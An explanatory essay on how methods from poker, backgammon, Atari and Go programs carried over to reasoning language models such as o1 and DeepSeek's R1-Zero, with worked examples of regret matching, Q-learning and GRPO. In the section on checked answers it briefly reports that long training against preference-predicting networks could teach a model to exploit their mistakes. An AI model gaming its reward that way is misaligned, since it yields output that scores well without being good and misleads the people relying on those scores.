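A good poker strategy has to mix its actions, for example by bluffing some of the time. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which researchers introduced in 2007, finds such mixtures by having a program play against itself over and over. At each decision point, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than its current mixture. It adds up these differences over all the rounds so far, and the total for an action a is its regret, R(a). In the next round it chooses by regret matching:

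p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

The sum covers every available action b. If the regrets are −10 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, the program never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25% of the time. If no regret is positive, it gives every action the same probability.

The method is "counterfactual" because the program weights each decision point by how often the cards and the opponent would lead there if the program always played towards it. It therefore keeps learning about situations it currently avoids. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium strategy, which does not lose on average to any opponent.

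Full-scale poker is too large for this calculation, so programs computed a strategy in advance for a simplified version of the game. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later joined OpenAI, recalls that the annual contest between research groups became a competition to scale up these strategies. In 2015, his group's program Claudico lost to four top professionals by an average of 9.1 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands over 80,000 hands (Brown, 2026, *RL for LLMs*).

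Its successor, Libratus, beat four leading professionals in 2017. Early in a hand, it used a strategy calculated in advance. In the later betting rounds, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. It could not treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, because the right play with one pair of cards depends on what the player would do with others. The calculation therefore included constraints that stopped the opponent from gaining by steering play into that part of the game.

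Pluribus extended this to six-player poker in 2019. It searched only a few moves ahead and assumed that each player could then choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. The theory's equilibrium guarantee does not cover six players, so Pluribus's victory over professionals was an experimental finding.

Libratus differed from Claudico in more than its search, so we can't use the two matches to measure how much the search helped. For evidence of that, Brown cites a comparison on a smaller poker game, from a 2017 paper he wrote with Tuomas Sandholm.

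### From poker to OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 performed better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

Brown traces his interest in thinking time to games. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says that in poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Language models, by contrast, answered immediately.

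In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown explains that AlphaGo's search worked in Go but not in poker. Methods for using extra thinking time were specific to their games, so he had no general way to give AI systems more of it. His team discussed how to make a language model go back and correct its mistakes. When they tried simply letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", it began to do this without further help.

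On this account, o1 drew on a finding from poker but not on the poker procedures themselves. Brown says those procedures break down as hidden information grows. In two-player hold'em, an opponent can hold one of 1,326 pairs of cards, few enough for a program to consider them all. In the board game Stratego, the 40 hidden pieces can be arranged in close to 40 factorial ways.

Public evidence partly supports this account. OpenAI lists Brown among 21 "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research, and his colleague Hunter Lightman remembers him repeatedly asking why they didn't let the model think for longer. But Brown says that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was already pursuing similar ideas with others when the two discussed the subject in late 2021. Many researchers at OpenAI mainly hoped to get more out of limited data and were less interested in giving models more time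 to think.

Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom OpenAI lists among the leaders of the o1 research, had also worked on a game-playing system, OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so outsiders can't compare it with any earlier program's. Brown's experience with poker very probably influenced what the team tried, but OpenAI might have developed o1 without it.

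### Temporal-difference learning after backgammon

TD-Gammon's reputation changed completely about twenty years after its success. In 1996 the survey *Reinforcement Learning* called it an open question whether anyone could repeat that success in another field. Attempts to apply the same method to chess, Go and checkers did worse. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a widespread belief that the method worked only for backgammon, perhaps because dice help a program to explore, as Pollack and Blair had argued.

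There was also a technical reason for doubt. Researchers had shown that methods in this family could become unstable when used with a neural network, with estimates drifting ever further from the correct values. Most of the field turned to simpler functions, such as weighted sums.

Mnih and colleagues returned to neural networks with a program that learned Atari games from the screen. It used Q-learning, a relative of TD-Gammon's method that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in a situation s, where TD-Gammon valued only positions. Training moves that estimate towards

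target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ possible in that situation. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.95. Like TD-Gammon, the program learns from its estimate for the next situation without waiting for the game to end.

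Successive screens in an Atari game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order can fit recent events at the expense of everything else. The Atari program therefore stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. A researcher had already combined replay with Q-learning and a simple network, but had used short descriptions of each situation as input. The Atari program could learn directly from the pixels because it used a convolutional network, a design that had recently transformed image recognition.

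DeepMind's 2013 Atari system, DQN, used one design for seven games and beat every earlier learning method on six of them and a human expert on three. Its settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders, where it skipped fewer frames because the usual number made the blinking lasers invisible. In 2015 DeepMind extended the work to 49 games and found that scores fell sharply without experience replay.

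The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) also describes disappointing results outside backgammon until the Atari program appeared. The networks, computers and training techniques of the time caused these failures, but someone judging TD-Gammon in 2005 would have had good reason to call its method specific to backgammon. A lack of adoption is therefore weak evidence against an idea while something important that it depends on may still be missing.

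The link to TD-Gammon is easy to establish, because Mnih and colleagues name its design as a starting point. Plaat also credits it with inspiring the work that led to the Atari program and AlphaGo. But the algorithm did not originate in backgammon. Q-learning dates from 1989, before TD-Gammon, and Arthur Samuel had used a related idea in a checkers program in the 1950s. TD-Gammon contributed the evidence that a neural network could learn this way and play extremely well, which gave people a reason to try again.

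### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

A Go program doesn't need anyone to grade its games, because the rules determine the winner. DeepSeek applied a similar principle to a language model, R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1. For a mathematics question, a simple program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming question, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for separating its working from its answer.

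GRPO turns these rewards into training. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 in this case), and each answer receives an advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for layout. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the text of the right answers more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and training doesn't favour any answer over another.

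R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so.

The same principle leaves different gaps in games, formal proofs and ordinary language:

| Setting | What the computer checks | Where new practice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The result of the game | Self-play |
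| AlphaProof | Every step of a proof | Mathematical statements in Lean |
| R1-Zero | The final answer or the output of code | Questions with known answers or tests |

R1-Zero earns the full accuracy reward for a flawed argument that happens to end with the right number, while Lean would reject the argument. R1-Zero also had no opponent that improved along with it. Brown argues that self-play cannot simply fill this gap, because it is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. Self-play in mathematics could lead to very strange behaviour.

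R1-Zero also began as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, whereas AlphaZero began with random play. The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve their scores on its main mathematics test, while larger models did much better. Size was not the only factor. A 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on the contest after this kind of training, compared with 7.9% for its standard version.

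The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, and both systems skipped imitating human solutions, but these similarities are weak evidence that R1-Zero's method came from AlphaGo Zero. STaR, a method in which a language model writes out solutions and then trains on those that reached the right answer, is among the closest predecessors that DeepSeek discusses. Language researchers could have arrived at this idea without any knowledge of Go.

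Researchers disagree about how much training on checked answers can improve a general model. DeepSeek found that its automatic checks worked for short, definite answers but poorly for long writing, where correctness is partly a matter of judgement. For such tasks it used examples written in advance and neural networks that predict human preferences, but longer training against those networks could teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Brown responds to the broader worry about relying on checked answers by pointing to OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes useful long reports even though their quality is hard to check. This shows that reasoning models can work outside mathematics and code, but OpenAI has not published the training method, so it is unclear whether the ability came from training on checked answers.

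### Tree search in language models

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo and AlphaZero more directly, but this worked poorly. The team had the model divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to explore different continuations, and used a value network to judge them. They then trained the model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

DeepSeek reports two main obstacles to using Go-style search with a language model. The first is the number of possibilities. Its model chooses each token from more than 100,000 options, so looking two tokens ahead gives over ten billion possibilities, compared with 62,500 for two moves in Go. Limiting the number of continuations made the search manageable but could trap the model in a poor line of reasoning. The second is that DeepSeek found it very hard to train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning,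 so it could not reproduce the cycle of improvement that had worked in Go.

A related attempt to reward each correct reasoning step had similar trouble, because it was hard to tell where one step ended and the next began, or whether a step was correct.

DeepSeek warned that these failures do not prove the approaches cannot work, and it published no scores for them. Tree search failed as a method of repeated training, but DeepSeek found that it could help a finished model answer questions if a value network already existed.

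Later experiments have had more success on small models. *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search during training with checked answers and reported an average of 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for models with 1.5 billion parameters. This took 5.7 times fewer processor-hours than training for longer without the search.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies another obstacle. Tree search gives a bonus to rarely visited branches. This can mislead it in text, because two branches may word the same argument differently and the search counts them separately. In one example, the search had visited a substitution argument eight times. It had visited a rewording of that argument and a different approach once each, so the standard formula gave the rewording the same bonus as the different approach.

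Their remedy is to estimate how familiar an argument is from the language model's internal numbers. Each time the search reaches a state, it assigns that state a new set of random values, each +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict them. Because the values are random, the network's best prediction is the average of those it has seen for that state. After n visits, the square of that average is typically about 1/n, so a small output indicates a familiar state. Similar states produce similar outputs, so two wordings of the same argument share a visit count.

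Using these counts in both training and answering questions gave higher average accuracy on five mathematics tests than standard tree search did, by 4.96 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.37 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Changing only the counts that the trained models used to answer questions raised accuracy by 3.79 and 2.71 points respectively. This second comparison may favour the new counts, because the models had trained with them.

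These results weaken the case against tree search but do not overturn DeepSeek's finding. The models were far smaller than the 671-billion-parameter model behind R1, and Zhang and colleagues note that training with tree search often gives only modest gains over methods like GRPO. AlphaZero's training loop worked in AlphaProof, but there Lean defined the steps and checked each one. Tree search seems to carry over to language most easily where something can supply clear moves and reliable scores, as in Go.

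### From specialised mathematics systems to general models

Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad result came from two specialised systems, but the higher scores of 2025, on different problems, came from general language models, as did OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. OpenAI had gone through the same change internally. Lightman spent most of his first two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, and he says the team built several "bespoke systems" for this. An early version of o1 then outscored all of them. Specialists still worked on the general approach. Alex Wei told Scientific American that he belonged to an OpenAI team called MathGen, which decided to prepare a model for the 2025 olympiad only a few months beforehand.

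Lightman worked on both the bespoke systems and o1, so he could have applied lessons from the older systems to o1 even if the team reused none of their code. OpenAI has not said which lessons, if any, it kept. Specialised systems can also remain useful alongside general models, as AlphaProof did in the work on Kakeya sets.

GRPO is a much clearer case of a method passing from a specialised system to a general-purpose model. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a language model specialised for mathematics. About a year later, the company used it to train R1, which handles far more than mathematics, and cited the earlier paper. But DeepSeek had designed GRPO to be simpler and use fewer resources than PPO, so a team with more computing power might have trained a similar model without it.
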